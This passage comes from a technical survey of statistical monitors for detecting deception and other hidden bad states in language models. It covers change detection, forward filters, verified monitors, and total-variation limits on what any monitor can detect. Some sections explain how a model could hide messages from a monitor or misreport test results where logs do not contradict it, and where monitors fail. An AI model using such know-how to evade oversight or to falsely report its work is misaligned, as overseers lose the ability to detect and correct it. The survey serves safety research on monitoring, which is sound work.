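Change detection can also run across conversations, with each completed conversation as one step. Xie argues that such alarms should become central tools for deployed language models. A system that passes its tests before release can change afterwards, when the developer updates the model, a document collection goes out of date or users start asking different questions. A sequential alarm can detect that the system's behaviour has changed, whereas testing individual answers shows only whether each one is good. Xie's paper reports no experiments, but the theory gives some idea of what such monitoring could achieve.

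Suppose the share of answers with a hallucination rises from 2% to 3%, and a perfect checker labels every answer. The KL divergence is 0.0022 nats per answer. With one false alarm per million answers, the formula gives a delay of about 6,200 answers. A service with 100,000 conversations a day, each with one answer, would detect the rise in about an hour and a half and have a false alarm every ten days.

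A noisy probe would still be useful here. If it caught 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 5% of good answers, the share of flagged answers would rise from 6.7% to 7.55%, and detecting the change would take about 25,000 answers, or six hours. That much data makes up for the probe's errors, provided its error rates remain stable. The probe would be a poor basis for blocking individual answers, though, because only 27% of the answers it flagged before the change would contain a hallucination.

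If the probe's error rates change, an alarm is ambiguous. A rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 5.9%, perhaps because users had moved on to a new topic, would produce the same 7.55% with no increase in hallucinations. Xie therefore treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, and lists recalibration, an audit, human review, switching to a fallback system and suspending a feature as possible responses. The operator may also have to suspend any guarantees from the earlier calibration until it has rebuilt them with data from after the change.

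## Estimating the hidden state with a model of how it evolves

Unlike Shiryaev's rule, a monitor based on a hidden Markov chain can allow for a return from the bad state to the benign one, if the operator supplies a probability for that transition. The monitor keeps a running estimate of the probability that the current state is bad, which statisticians call the belief. The belief can fall as well as rise, so the monitor suits an agent that deceives for a few steps and then returns to honest work.

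### The forward filter

The forward filter updates the belief after every reading. Let a be the onset probability (the chance of moving from benign to bad at any step), s the persistence (the chance that a bad state continues for another step) and p the belief after the previous reading. The filter first predicts the probability that the next step is bad,

q = s × p + a × (1 − p)

and then updates the odds with the likelihood ratio L of the new reading:

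new odds = L × q / (1 − q)

With s = 1, this is Shiryaev's calculation.

In the hallucination data that Itkin studied, the onset probability was about 0.004 per token and the persistence was 0.907. Suppose a monitor that uses these rates initially assigns probability 1 to the benign state, then gets three readings in a row, each with a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Reading | Predicted probability, q | Odds after the reading | Belief |
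|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 24.5 | 0.96 |

The second reading is no stronger evidence than the first, but it updates a predicted probability of 7.1% instead of 0.4%, because a bad state usually continues once it has begun. If each step were bad with the same long-run frequency (4.1%) but independently of the step before, each of these readings would give a belief of 0.46, however many high readings came before it.

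The prediction step also gives old evidence less weight over time. After the three readings, the belief would fall from 0.96 to 0.87 if the next reading were uninformative (L = 1), and to 0.25 if it favoured the benign state by 20 to 1.

q stays between 0.004 and 0.907 whatever the earlier readings were. The lower limit serves the same purpose as CUSUM's reset to zero, but CUSUM has no upper limit. If CUSUM kept running through 100 readings, each with a ratio of 20, it would need 100 equally strong benign readings to return to zero, whereas two would lower the filter's belief to 2%.

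At a persistence of 0.907, the bad state lasts about 11 steps on average, which gives a weak probe little time to detect it. In the running example, an average bad score has a likelihood ratio of only 1.65, so it would take 12 such readings in a row to raise the belief in the bad state above 50%.

### When the model is wrong

Like Shiryaev's rule, the filter needs an onset probability, which for deception has to be a guess. The next table repeats the three readings with onset probabilities ten times too low and ten times too high.

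| Onset probability | Belief after 1 reading | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A tenfold error changes the odds by a factor of about ten, so one reading with a ratio of 20 more than offsets it. With the weak probe of the running example, offsetting it would take nearly five bad steps.

Treating dependent readings as independent causes larger errors. Suppose that 1% of episodes involve a text, such as a spy novel, on which the probe gives high scores whether or not the state is bad. The filter can represent this by including the kind of text in the hidden state. The same three high readings then give a belief of 0.26 instead of 0.96, because a misleading text is the more likely explanation. A fourth high reading would lower the belief to 0.25, since a long run of high scores fits a spy novel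 better than a bad state that usually ends after 11 steps.

These errors needn't raise the false-alarm rate. As with CUSUM, an operator can calibrate the threshold on the belief's highest value in each benign task. A monitor with a poor model will then miss more cases, but its false-alarm rate will stay within the chosen limit as long as the calibration tasks resemble those in use. The operator still can't interpret a belief of 0.96 as a 96% probability.

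In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) ran a two-state filter on the written reasoning of open models solving maths problems. The hidden state was whether the attempt would end in a correct answer, so the results apply to deception only by analogy. The readings included numerical scores, phrases such as self-corrections, and clusters of similar activations. The researchers call the filter misspecified because each reading covers all the text so far, so successive readings overlap heavily.

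When its reading was a single numerical score, the filter gave more accurate probabilities than a moving average in all nine main comparisons, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. But the filter had a higher AUROC than the best simple baseline in only one of the nine. When the readings were clusters of activations, the filter's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.10 above that baseline's in seven comparisons and slightly below it in the other two. In Itkin's results, too, most of the improvement came from a better score, and less came from how the monitor accumulated it.

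### From belief to risk

The probability that the state is bad doesn't determine how urgent an alarm is. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) attach a risk to each unseen state, such as the probability of a crash within a given number of steps. The monitor's estimate of the current risk is the average over the states, weighted by the belief in each:

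risk = Σ belief(state) × risk(state)

Suppose an agent can be honest, evasive or about to sabotage its task, and the chances of irreversible damage within ten steps are 0, 5% and 90%. If a monitor gives these states probabilities of 35%, 60% and 5%, the risk is 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 7.5%. If the probabilities are 85%, 5% and 10%, the risk is 9.25%, although the agent is much more likely to be honest. An alarm based on the total probability of misbehaviour, which is 65% in the first case and 15% in the second, would wrongly rank the first as riskier.

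In Junges and colleagues' main example, an aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may be crossing the runway. The aircraft's sensor sometimes misreports the vehicle's position but is more accurate at close range. The monitor has to decide from the whole series of readings whether the landing is too risky to continue.

### Choices without probabilities

A Markov chain requires a probability for every move, but we may not know how likely the vehicle's driver is to wait, or how likely a user is to make a dangerous request. A Markov decision process can include choices with no assigned probability, called nondeterminism, alongside moves with known probabilities. To be safe, the monitor has to report the highest risk that any pattern of choices could produce. In the landing example, after the same three readings, the probability that the vehicle is still in the middle of its crossing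 can be 0.01% or 2.9%, depending on the choices made.

With two hidden states, this is easy to handle because the monitor only has to track the lowest and highest possible beliefs. If the onset probability could take any value from 0.0004 to 0.04 at each step, the belief after the three readings above would lie between 0.73 and 0.99.

With more states, the possible beliefs fill a region with many corners. The highest risk always occurs at a corner, so the monitor needs to track only the corners. But Junges and colleagues constructed models with 2n + 1 states in which the region has 2ⁿ corners. At n = 30, the monitor would have to track more than a billion beliefs for a model with 61 states. It can't keep only the riskiest beliefs, because a later reading may turn a low-risk belief into the riskiest one. It also can't round small probabilities down to zero, because the next reading may be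 possible only in a state it has ruled out, and it would then treat that reading as impossible.

Their alternative is model checking, a family of methods for computing what a formal model can do. Once the readings are known, the method

1. makes a separate copy of every state for each step of the series
2. sends any path that disagrees with a reading back to the start, so that only paths consistent with all the readings reach the end
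3. adds a final move from each last state to "harm", with a probability equal to that state's risk (rescaled if necessary), and otherwise to "safe"
4. finds the choices that make "harm" most likely.

The last step is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of readings. The method avoids the explosion because it optimises the choices for one known series of readings and one known risk, so it doesn't need to store every belief that might matter later. But its memory use grows with every reading.

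Junges and colleagues ran both methods on 50 random series per model, with a limit of one second per reading. The table shows how many series each method completed up to 500 readings.

| Model | States | Filtering | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
| Landing, sensor that switches between two conditions | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
| Robot avoiding another whose intention is hidden | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
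| Robot avoiding another that is often out of view | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

A model's size was a poor predictor of how hard it was to filter. Filtering worked on the largest model, where few states fitted the readings at any time, and failed on a model less than a hundredth of the size. The result in the second row is discouraging for probes, because a sensor with changing conditions is a natural way to represent a probe whose errors depend on the topic.

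### Learned and verified monitors

A monitor can also do most of its computation in advance. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) describes how to turn a known hidden Markov model into a finite automaton, a small machine that moves between a fixed set of states as readings arrive and raises an alarm in some of them. While running, the monitor only looks up the next state in a table and doesn't calculate any probabilities.

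In one example, a car can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and its sensor can't distinguish ice from being off the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car has left the road is 10%. After "dry, icy, icy", it is 13/22, or 59%. For an alarm threshold of 25% and series of up to three readings, the correct automaton therefore raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row.

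For larger models, a learning algorithm builds a candidate automaton, using a filter to determine whether particular series should raise an alarm. A verifier then checks whether the candidate is correct for every series up to a fixed length by searching for a missed or false alarm, and returns any counterexample to the algorithm.

The verifier matters because random testing can miss rare dangerous series. Van der Maas and Junges compared their method with a baseline that tested each candidate on up to 100,000 random series. The baseline's final monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks, while the verified monitors had no errors. One verification covered about 10²² possible series.

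They also allowed an inconclusive zone. In one experiment, a monitor had to raise an alarm if the risk was above 35% and stay silent if it was below 10%, but could do either in between. This made the monitors two to five times smaller than those with a single threshold at 30%, and in some cases much faster to learn. The automaton still has only two outputs, but an operator who wanted a third could send cases in the zone to a reviewer, as the Gemini cascade does with mid-range probe scores.

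Checking a monitor is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even for the three-state road model and a two-state automaton, checking for false alarms took at most a second for series of up to 10 readings but about 21 minutes for series of up to 25. A language model's answer can contain hundreds of tokens, so a probe that reads every token could produce a much longer series. The method also needs a finite set of possible readings, so an operator would first have to sort probe scores into a few bands.

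"Verified" means correct relative to the hidden Markov model. If skidding on ice is actually twice as likely as assumed, the automaton will still pass every check but raise its alarms too late.

### When the chain is unknown

*Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement for a known model. The monitor is given neither the number of states nor the transition probabilities, but it can restart the system at any time and detect when the current state has occurred before.

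The aim is to restart unsuccessful runs until the system settles into one that satisfies a given specification. Some specifications concern the infinite future, such as "the server will always eventually answer another request". No finite series of observations can prove or refute this, because the server might later stop or resume answering. But a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting, so a monitor that sees the same states recur can guess that the chain has entered such a set.

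Esparza and colleagues' cautious monitor restarts the system as soon as it appears to be trapped in a set of states that violates the specification. Their bold monitor first waits until the system has visited every state in the set many times, and it waits longer after each wrong guess. If runs that satisfy the specification have positive probability, then with probability 1 both monitors restart the system only finitely often and the last run satisfies the specification.

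The monitors can meet this guarantee and still be very slow. In a chain of 20 states where the system is equally likely to stay put or move on at each state, the cautious monitor restarts at the first repeat, so only about one attempt in a million gets through. The bold monitor avoids this problem. Given a lower bound on the chain's transition probabilities, it can also limit the share of good runs that it restarts, much like a false-alarm budget. But on some other chains, every monitor needs exponentially many steps, even if it is given the chain.

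Esparza and Grande (2023), in *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems*, relaxed the requirement to observe the states. Their tester looks for a run that violates the specification, and only has to observe whether the basic facts in the specification hold at each step. For "x is positive infinitely often", it only needs the sign of x. This would work for a rule about an agent's visible actions, such as which tools it calls, but not for the rule "the agent is never deceptive", because the monitor can't observe whether the agent is deceptive at a given step.

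### State models of AI systems

The forward filter will run on any series of probe scores, but the theorems about risk and verified monitors require a correct state model. Nobody has a trusted one for a language model's cognition. Researchers would have to know which states exist, how the language model moves between them and how each affects the probe's scores. Itkin could estimate the transition rates for hallucination because annotators had marked the false passages. No comparable labels exist for strategic deception. Fitting a chain to unlabelled scores would produce states, but they might correspond to topics of conversation instead of honesty and deception.

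The methods for unknown chains rely on states that recur, but a language model never returns to exactly the same context during an episode, because each new token lengthens it. An operator could group contexts into a few broad categories that do recur, but the next category might then depend on details the grouping left out. *ProbGuard* (2025) takes this approach to agents' behaviour, learning a Markov chain over symbolic descriptions of what an agent does and intervening when the chain predicts a violation. In tests on embodied agents and autonomous driving, it improved safety while preserving task performance. Its states describe visible behaviour, so it doesn't need a theory of the agent's intentions.

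*Belief at Risk* (2026) applies a filter to AI agents by fixing a finite list of hidden states before the experiment and assuming transition probabilities between them. Because the likelihood of the observations is unavailable, a language model reads each observation and assigns a probability to every state, and the filter uses these probabilities as evidence. A parameter reduces their weight to allow for overconfidence. The probabilities may already include the language model's estimate of how common each state is, in which case the filter counts the base rate twice. A related paper, *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), calls errors of this kind filtering risk. It warns that the list of states may be incomplete or wrong, and that every later forecast and decision depends on the belief.

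*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposed a more ambitious state model, which divides the hidden state of an AI system into one fast part that follows the current interaction and three slow parts that represent risks from the system's data, hardware and model. A monitor predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one is, infers which part of the state could explain the surprise, and may then change the system's configuration. The monitor treats the system as a black box, so it reads no activations, although probe scores could in principle be added to its observations.

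Banerjee and Raju prove many guarantees, but each depends on strong assumptions. Attributing a fault to the right component requires data, hardware and model faults to affect the system's behaviour in distinguishable ways. Their bound on the detection delay assumes that the filter has the correct model of the new dynamics from the moment they change, even though much of that information is what a detector is meant to provide.

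They haven't yet tested the system experimentally. Their one worked example uses invented numbers for an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The assistant gives a confident answer without citing a source, and the monitor had assigned this kind of response a probability of 4%. The surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.2 nats, which exceeds the threshold of 2.5, so the monitor flags the answer for investigation. It separately calculates a 97.7% probability of elevated data risk and restricts the assistant's sources. But if the 4% were accurate for normal operation, the monitor would flag at least one ordinary answer in 25. A surprising reading is evidence of a fault only if it is more probable when there is a fault, and they assume this instead of measuring it.

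## When no monitor can tell two hidden states apart

A reading is evidence of the bad state only if it is more probable in that state than in the benign one. If both states produced every reading with the same probability, no monitor could do better than guessing. In less extreme cases, the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of readings limits how accurate any monitor can be.

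### The limit for one reading

For any monitor that decides from a single reading,

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

To prove this, let A be the set of readings that raise an alarm. The detection rate is P₁(A), the probability of A in the bad state, and the false-positive rate is P₀(A), its probability in the benign state. Balanced accuracy therefore equals

½ × [P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] = ½ + ½ × [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

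The last bracket is the difference between an event's probabilities under the two states, and TV is the largest such difference. A monitor that makes some decisions at random is a mixture of deterministic monitors, so its balanced accuracy is an average of theirs and can't exceed the limit either.

A monitor reaches the limit if it raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1, because A then contains exactly the readings that are more probable in the bad state. In the running example, TV is 0.38, so no monitor that sees one score can have a balanced accuracy above 0.69. The bound is less informative at strict thresholds. With a 1% false-positive rate, it allows a detection rate of up to 39%, but the best rule achieves only 9%.

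The "reading" can be anything the monitor sees, such as a token's score, a full activation or an entire transcript. Processing a reading can't increase the total variation distance (TV) between the two states, because any event defined on the output corresponds to an event on the input. A probe's scores in the two states therefore can't be further apart in TV than the activations it reads, but they can be much closer together.

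### Missing signal and unused signal

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, used this bound to distinguish what no monitor could detect from what particular monitors missed. In the experiment, an assistant serves many customers, and one asks for a personal detail such as a delivery address. The assistant gives either that customer's own information or, in a leak, someone else's. The monitor reads only the conversation.

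Xu controlled TV exactly. In the basic version, a program drew two values from a pool of four plausible ones and tossed a fair coin to decide which was the customer's own. The conversations then had the same distribution whether or not there was a leak, so TV was 0. To add a visible signal, the program took some of the leaked values from a different field, which produced replies such as "your delivery address is O+". TV equaled the share of leaks with this error.

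Nine language models acted as monitors. At a TV of 0 they performed at chance, which is the best any monitor can do. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right field was always correct, while the models' balanced accuracy averaged 0.609 and the best model reached 0.70. Xu then added one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the value was of the right kind. For the seven models tested with this prompt, the average rose from 0.589 to 0.838 at a TV of 1 and stayed at chance at a TV of 0.

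Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from perfect accuracy into three parts. The irreducible part is ½ − TV/2. The knowledge part is the additional loss for even the best monitor in some restricted class, for example because it has information about what addresses look like in general but not about which ones are on file. The utilisation part is any further loss specific to the monitor being used.

| Leaked value | TV | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
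|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable with the customer's own | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | about 0 |
| From the wrong field | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Right field, but a value that only the experimenter knew to be a sign of a leak | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | about 0 |

The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind the best current ones. A newer model might use much more of the signal in the second row, but no model could improve on the first row. Accuracy there stayed between 0.496 and 0.503 even when Xu lengthened the conversations from 2 turns to 64.

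The models did better with more information. Xu reran the request with other customers' data changed, and accuracy rose to 0.90 when the models received both replies and a rule for comparing them. Accuracy stayed at 0.504 when Xu asked them to imagine the second reply instead.

The same division applies to probes. In the earlier example, a network represents what it believes and what it asserts along separate directions. Suppose all four combinations of true and false are equally common. The best linear boundary catches every lie but flags half the honest statements, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A non-linear probe could reach 1, so the missing 0.25 comes entirely from the restriction to linear probes.

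A statistical difference can also be computationally infeasible to detect. For example, a good cipher's output is far from random in total variation, but nobody without the key can tell it from random noise in a reasonable time.

### Watching for an unlimited time

A series of readings may distinguish two states that a single reading cannot. In the driving example from van der Maas and Junges, the sensor gives the same reading on ice as off the road, so TV for that reading is 0. But a car on ice may be back on dry road at the next step, while a car that has left the road stays off it. The longer the run of icy readings, the more likely it is that the car has left the road.

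Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, determined when this kind of evidence is enough. They consider two known hidden Markov chains, each with finitely many states and possible readings, and a monitor that sees one series of readings from one of them. The chains are distinguishable if, for every error rate ε above zero, some monitor raises an alarm on at least 1 − ε of the series from the first chain and on at most ε of those from the second. Their theorem is:

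Two hidden Markov chains are distinguishable if and only if the total variation distance between their distributions over infinite series is 1.

One direction follows from the definition of TV. The monitor's alarm is an event whose probabilities in the two chains differ by at least 1 − 2ε. If such a monitor exists for every ε, then TV can't be less than 1.

Conversely, if the TV is 1, some set of infinite series has probability 1 in the first chain and 0 in the second. In one of Kiefer and Sistla's examples, the set contains every series in which the long-run share of the letter a is 5/7. A monitor can't read an infinite series, but it can approximate the set as closely as necessary by reading a long enough initial part. Counting letters isn't always enough, because some pairs of chains differ only in the order of their readings.

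An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two chains are distinguishable. It solves a linear program for each state of one chain. If the answer is yes, a monitor that picks the more likely chain after N × m readings has an error probability of at most

2 × e^(−c²N/18)

where m is the total number of states in the two chains. The constant c, which can also be computed in polynomial time, measures how different the chains remain. Whatever the monitor has seen so far, there is some set of possible next m readings whose probabilities in the two chains differ by at least c.

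The error therefore falls exponentially, but the formula greatly overestimates how many readings are needed. Suppose one chain produces the letter a with probability 0.6 at each step and the other with probability 0.4. With Kiefer and Sistla's values for this pair, c = 0.1 and m = 4, the formula requires about 38,000 readings for an error of 1%. Checking which letter is more common would reach the same error after about 130 readings.

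They also describe a monitor that runs until it raises an alarm. The probability that it ever does so is 1 in the bad chain and at most ε in the benign chain. Like Ville's rule, it raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/ε.

### Distinguishable, but slowly

Even if two chains are distinguishable, a monitor might need an impractically long series of readings to distinguish them. Darwin and Kiefer (2022), in *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models*, proved that the log likelihood ratio divided by the number of readings always converges to a limit. This limit replaces the KL divergence in the formula for the length of Wald's test. When the false-positive rate α is small, the number of readings the test needs is about ln(1/α) divided by the absolute value of the limit.

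One of their examples uses models of sleep, based on brain recordings from 51 healthy people and 51 with a disease. Each reading summarises 30 seconds of sleep and adds about 0.008 nats of evidence on average. By the formula, recognising a diseased sleeper with a 1% false-positive rate takes about 580 readings, or nearly five hours of sleep.

### Chains that are different but not distinguishable

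Two chains are equivalent if they give every finite series of readings the same probability, which means TV is 0. Kiefer and Sistla show by example that some pairs are neither equivalent nor distinguishable. In another such pair, described by Darwin and Kiefer, the first reading is b with probability 3/4 in chain 1 and 1/2 in chain 2, and otherwise it is a.

- After a, the two chains produce later letters with different probabilities, so a patient monitor can eventually identify the chain with as much confidence as it likes.
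- After b, the chains behave identically forever. The likelihood ratio is 3/2 after the first reading and never changes again.

The best monitor guesses chain 1 after b, and after a it waits until it is nearly certain. It is then almost always right about chain 1 but right about chain 2 only half the time, so its balanced accuracy approaches 0.75. The formula gives the same limit, since TV is 0.5.

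Darwin and Kiefer prove that in chain 2 the likelihood ratio always converges to a finite number. It converges to zero with probability 1 exactly when the chains are distinguishable. Otherwise it has some chance of converging to a positive number, as it does here at 3/2, and then more readings can't resolve the remaining doubt.

If the monitor could restart the chain repeatedly from the same initial state, it could distinguish any two chains that aren't equivalent. Kiefer and Sistla note that some short series of readings must be more probable in one chain than in the other, so the monitor can count how often that series occurs. In the example, the first readings from about 75 restarts would reduce both error rates to 1%.

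For a language model, a restart means generating a new response to the same prompt, not scoring the same text again. An auditor can collect hundreds of responses before release and estimate how often the model deceives. But if the model deceives in only some of its responses, this estimate doesn't reveal whether a particular response to a user is deceptive. An operator deciding about that response still has only one series.

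### Monitorability

In runtime verification, the monitor usually watches a single system whose runs may turn out good or bad. In 2011, Sistla, Žefran and Feng called a system monitorable if a monitor can make both missed and false alarms as rare as the operator wants. They claimed that no algorithm could decide whether a finite-state system is monitorable.

Kiefer and Sistla showed that this claim was wrong. The chain can become trapped in certain sets of states, and the user labels each set good or bad. Kiefer and Sistla construct one chain that behaves like the original chain's bad runs and another that behaves like its good runs. The original system is monitorable exactly when these two chains are distinguishable, so the polynomial-time algorithm for distinguishability also decides whether a system is monitorable.

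The definition requires that a run's label eventually become permanent. "The agent has deceived the user at least once" meets this requirement because once true, it stays true. But if the deception ends and leaves no trace in later readings, the good and bad runs look the same from then on.

### A shared bias limits even an endless series

A probe bias that stays fixed within each episode can permanently limit the monitor's accuracy, even if every step is bad. In the earlier example, a quarter of the variance of the scores came from such a bias. Over infinitely many steps, the other noise averages out, leaving the episode's exact mean score. But that mean is the sum of the state's effect (0 or 1) and the bias, and the monitor can't separate the two.

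The bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two states remain 2 standard deviations apart. TV is 2Φ(1) − 1 = 0.68, and balanced accuracy can't exceed 0.84. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate approaches 37%, only a little above the 31% after 16 steps. Even with unlimited readings, this probe can't distinguish the states better than four readings without a shared bias would.

This limit applies to episodes that are bad from start to finish. If an agent worked honestly for a long time and then began to deceive, its average score would rise by 1 within the same episode. A monitor could detect that rise even if the bias were large, as long as the bias stayed constant. But a change of topic could alter the bias and look like a change of state.

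Whether two states are distinguishable can depend on small details. Suppose the bias is +0.5 in half of all episodes and −0.5 in the other half. A benign episode with the positive bias then has the same mean, 0.5, as a bad episode with the negative bias, so no amount of time raises TV above 0.5. If the negative bias is −0.4 instead, the four possible means all differ and the states become distinguishable. But the closest two means differ by only 0.1, and telling them apart with 1% error rates would take about 1,600 steps, so the change makes almost no difference to an operator whose episodes last 100 steps.

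### Brief events and fading evidence

If the bad state lasts only one step, watching for longer doesn't add evidence. In the running example, the total evidence is 0.5 nats, TV is 0.38 and balanced accuracy can't exceed 0.69, even if the step to check is known in advance. Usually it isn't. If the bad step is equally likely to be any of 100 steps, TV falls to about 0.05 and the best possible balanced accuracy to 0.53, because any of the 99 benign steps might also look bad by chance.

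A brief event is hard to detect only if the signal is weak. If the one bad step raised the mean score by 4 instead of 1, it would provide 8 nats of evidence, and TV would be 0.95 for a monitor that knew which step to check.

Evidence can also fade gradually. Suppose the readings are independent given the state, with a standard deviation of 1, and the bad state raises the mean by μₙ at step n. The total evidence is half the sum of the squares μₙ². As the monitor keeps watching, TV approaches 1 if this sum is infinite and a limit below 1 if it is finite.

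| Rise in the mean at step n | Total evidence | TV after infinitely many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the first step, then 0 | 0.5 nats | 0.38 |
| Starts at 1 and halves at each step | 0.67 nats | 0.44 |
| 1/n | 0.82 nats | 0.48 |
| 1/√n | unlimited | 1 |
| 1 at every step | unlimited | 1 |

The fourth row is another case where success is possible only in theory, because it would take about five million steps to collect the 8 nats that 16 steps provide in the running example.

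Shizuo Kakutani proved a more general rule in 1948. It uses the overlap between the two densities at a step,

overlap = ∫ √(f₀(x) × f₁(x)) dx

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never overlap. With independent steps, the overlap for the whole series is the product of the overlaps at each step. Kakutani's criterion assumes that, at every step, each event that is possible in one state is also possible in the other. TV is then 1 if the infinite product is zero and below 1 if it is positive. In the second case, even an infinite series can't rule out either state with certainty.

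For the normal scores above, each overlap is e^(−μₙ²/8), so the product is positive exactly when the sum of the μₙ² is finite. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) derives both results from the fact that divergences add over independent steps. If the total KL divergence is finite, TV is below 1. The reverse is not always true, because extremely rare readings can make the KL divergence infinite while the distributions still overlap. A 1965 theorem of Shepp, restated in *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals. Part II* (2021), extends the sum-of-squares test to many kinds of non-normal noise.

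Kakutani's criterion requires independent readings, so it doesn't apply to the probe with a shared bias. For that probe, the rise in the mean never fades and the sum of its squares is infinite, but the total variation distance still levels off at 0.68.

### Why failed probes do not prove impossibility

These theorems establish what follows if two distributions are too similar. Nobody has measured how similar the activations of honest and deceptive models are, so none of the theorems shows that deception by a real language model is undetectable.

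Experiments can show that a distance is large, because the bound also works in reverse:

TV ≥ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

On lies that came from training, the Apollo-style probe that Cooney and colleagues tested had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, which alone would imply a TV of at least 0.04. Their Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.65 on the same kind of lie, which raises the minimum to 0.30. These figures are rough because they come from medians and the two probes read activations at different points. Still, they illustrate why a weak result doesn't set an upper limit on TV. However many probes have failed, another may find a signal that they missed.

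To prove that detection is impossible, researchers would have to know both distributions. Xu knew them because a program had generated the conversations. Kiefer and Sistla's algorithm needs the exact transition probabilities of both chains, which nobody has for a language model's honest and deceptive states. No measurement is needed to prove that detection is impossible when the model has received exactly the same input in two runs so far, because its activations are then identical.

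Xu also warns that even though no single transcript can logically prove a violation, TV may be above 0 for the systems an operator actually runs. For any transcript, we can imagine both a safe system and an unsafe one that would produce it. But the unsafe system might produce such transcripts a thousand times as often, in which case they would be strong evidence of a violation.

### What an observer cannot distinguish

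*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes similar limits, mostly without probabilities. Every observer divides the possible inputs into cells of inputs it can't tell apart. Anything the observer computes from what it perceives, including an alarm, must be the same for all the inputs in a cell.

If a probe gives two activations different scores, the activations must differ, but they can also differ when their scores are the same. A linear probe's score doesn't change when an activation moves at right angles to the probe's weights. In an activation with 4,000 entries, that leaves 3,999 independent directions along which the model could represent something without affecting the score. A low score from a deception probe therefore can't show that the model lacks a representation of deception.

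Mahran applies the same reasoning to hidden messages. Suppose a model encodes a message by replacing some of its outputs with others. A monitor that judges one output at a time can't detect the encoding if each of the cells it sorts outputs into appears as often as before (a TV of 0 between the cell frequencies). For example, suppose a monitor only sorts replies into "formal" and "informal", and an encoding swaps the two. If half of the normal replies are formal, the swap leaves both frequencies unchanged, but if 90% are formal, the share drops to 10% and the encoding is obvious. Only an encoding that keeps every output in its original cell is undetectable to the monitor whatever the normal mix of outputs.

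The account has a weakness when applied to probes because its cells are exact. A probe's unrounded scores differ between almost any two texts, so by this standard the probe distinguishes nearly everything, including pairs whose scores differ only because of irrelevant context. Mahran acknowledges that real perception is noisy and graded. TV is more useful for noisy scores because it measures how much a difference helps in telling two states apart. Mahran's results about concealment show only what a model could do. To imitate an honest model exactly, a deceptive one would have to know how that model behaves and be able to reproduce it.

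### Adding an independent channel

The partition account is most useful for choosing what else to monitor. Mahran shows that adding a monitor to a group helps the group distinguish more inputs only if the new monitor separates two inputs that none of the others can. A second copy of the same monitor therefore doesn't increase what the group can distinguish.

A model that controls one channel, such as its written report, can hide only the distinctions that every other channel misses. For example, suppose a coding agent reports on its tests, and a log it can't edit records whether the tests ran but not whether they passed. The agent could say that failed tests passed without being caught, but if it claimed to have run tests that it skipped, the log would contradict the report. A log that also recorded the results would reveal both lies.

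This guarantee holds only if the evaluator checks that the channels agree and the model can't influence the other channels. Asking the model to explain itself in the same report doesn't add an independent channel. An activation probe adds one only to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads.

A second channel can also raise the limit set by a shared bias. Suppose an operator adds another probe with the same signal and the same amount of bias as the first, and watches both for an unlimited time:

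| Monitor | TV | Highest balanced accuracy | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 0.68 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Two probes with the same bias | 0.68 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Two probes, biases correlated at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 49% |
| Two probes, independent biases | 0.84 | 0.92 | 69% |

Four probes with independent biases would detect 95%. Two probes trained on the same examples and reading the same layer are unlikely to have nearly independent biases. An operator can estimate the correlation between their biases from benign episodes alone, by checking whether episodes with a high average score on one probe also have a high average score on the other.

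## What activations can add to the visible text

The main alternative to a probe is a monitor that reads the transcript. A language model computes its activations from that same text, so it is not obvious that a probe can add anything.

### The information ceiling

Let O be everything the model has processed so far, A its activations, and Y whatever the monitor should predict, such as whether the agent's next action will break a rule. If the weights θ are fixed, the activations are a function of the text, A = f_θ(O). Gao states the consequence as

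I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y when an observer who already has O also gets A. It equals H(Y | O) − H(Y | O, A), where the entropy H measures uncertainty. Since O determines A, the two terms are equal. Any alarm rule h(A) is also a rule on the text, h(f_θ(O)), so the best possible text monitor is at least as good as the best possible activation monitor.

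Before probes were used for AI safety, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the activations of BERT, an early language model, contain no more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence itself does. They concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

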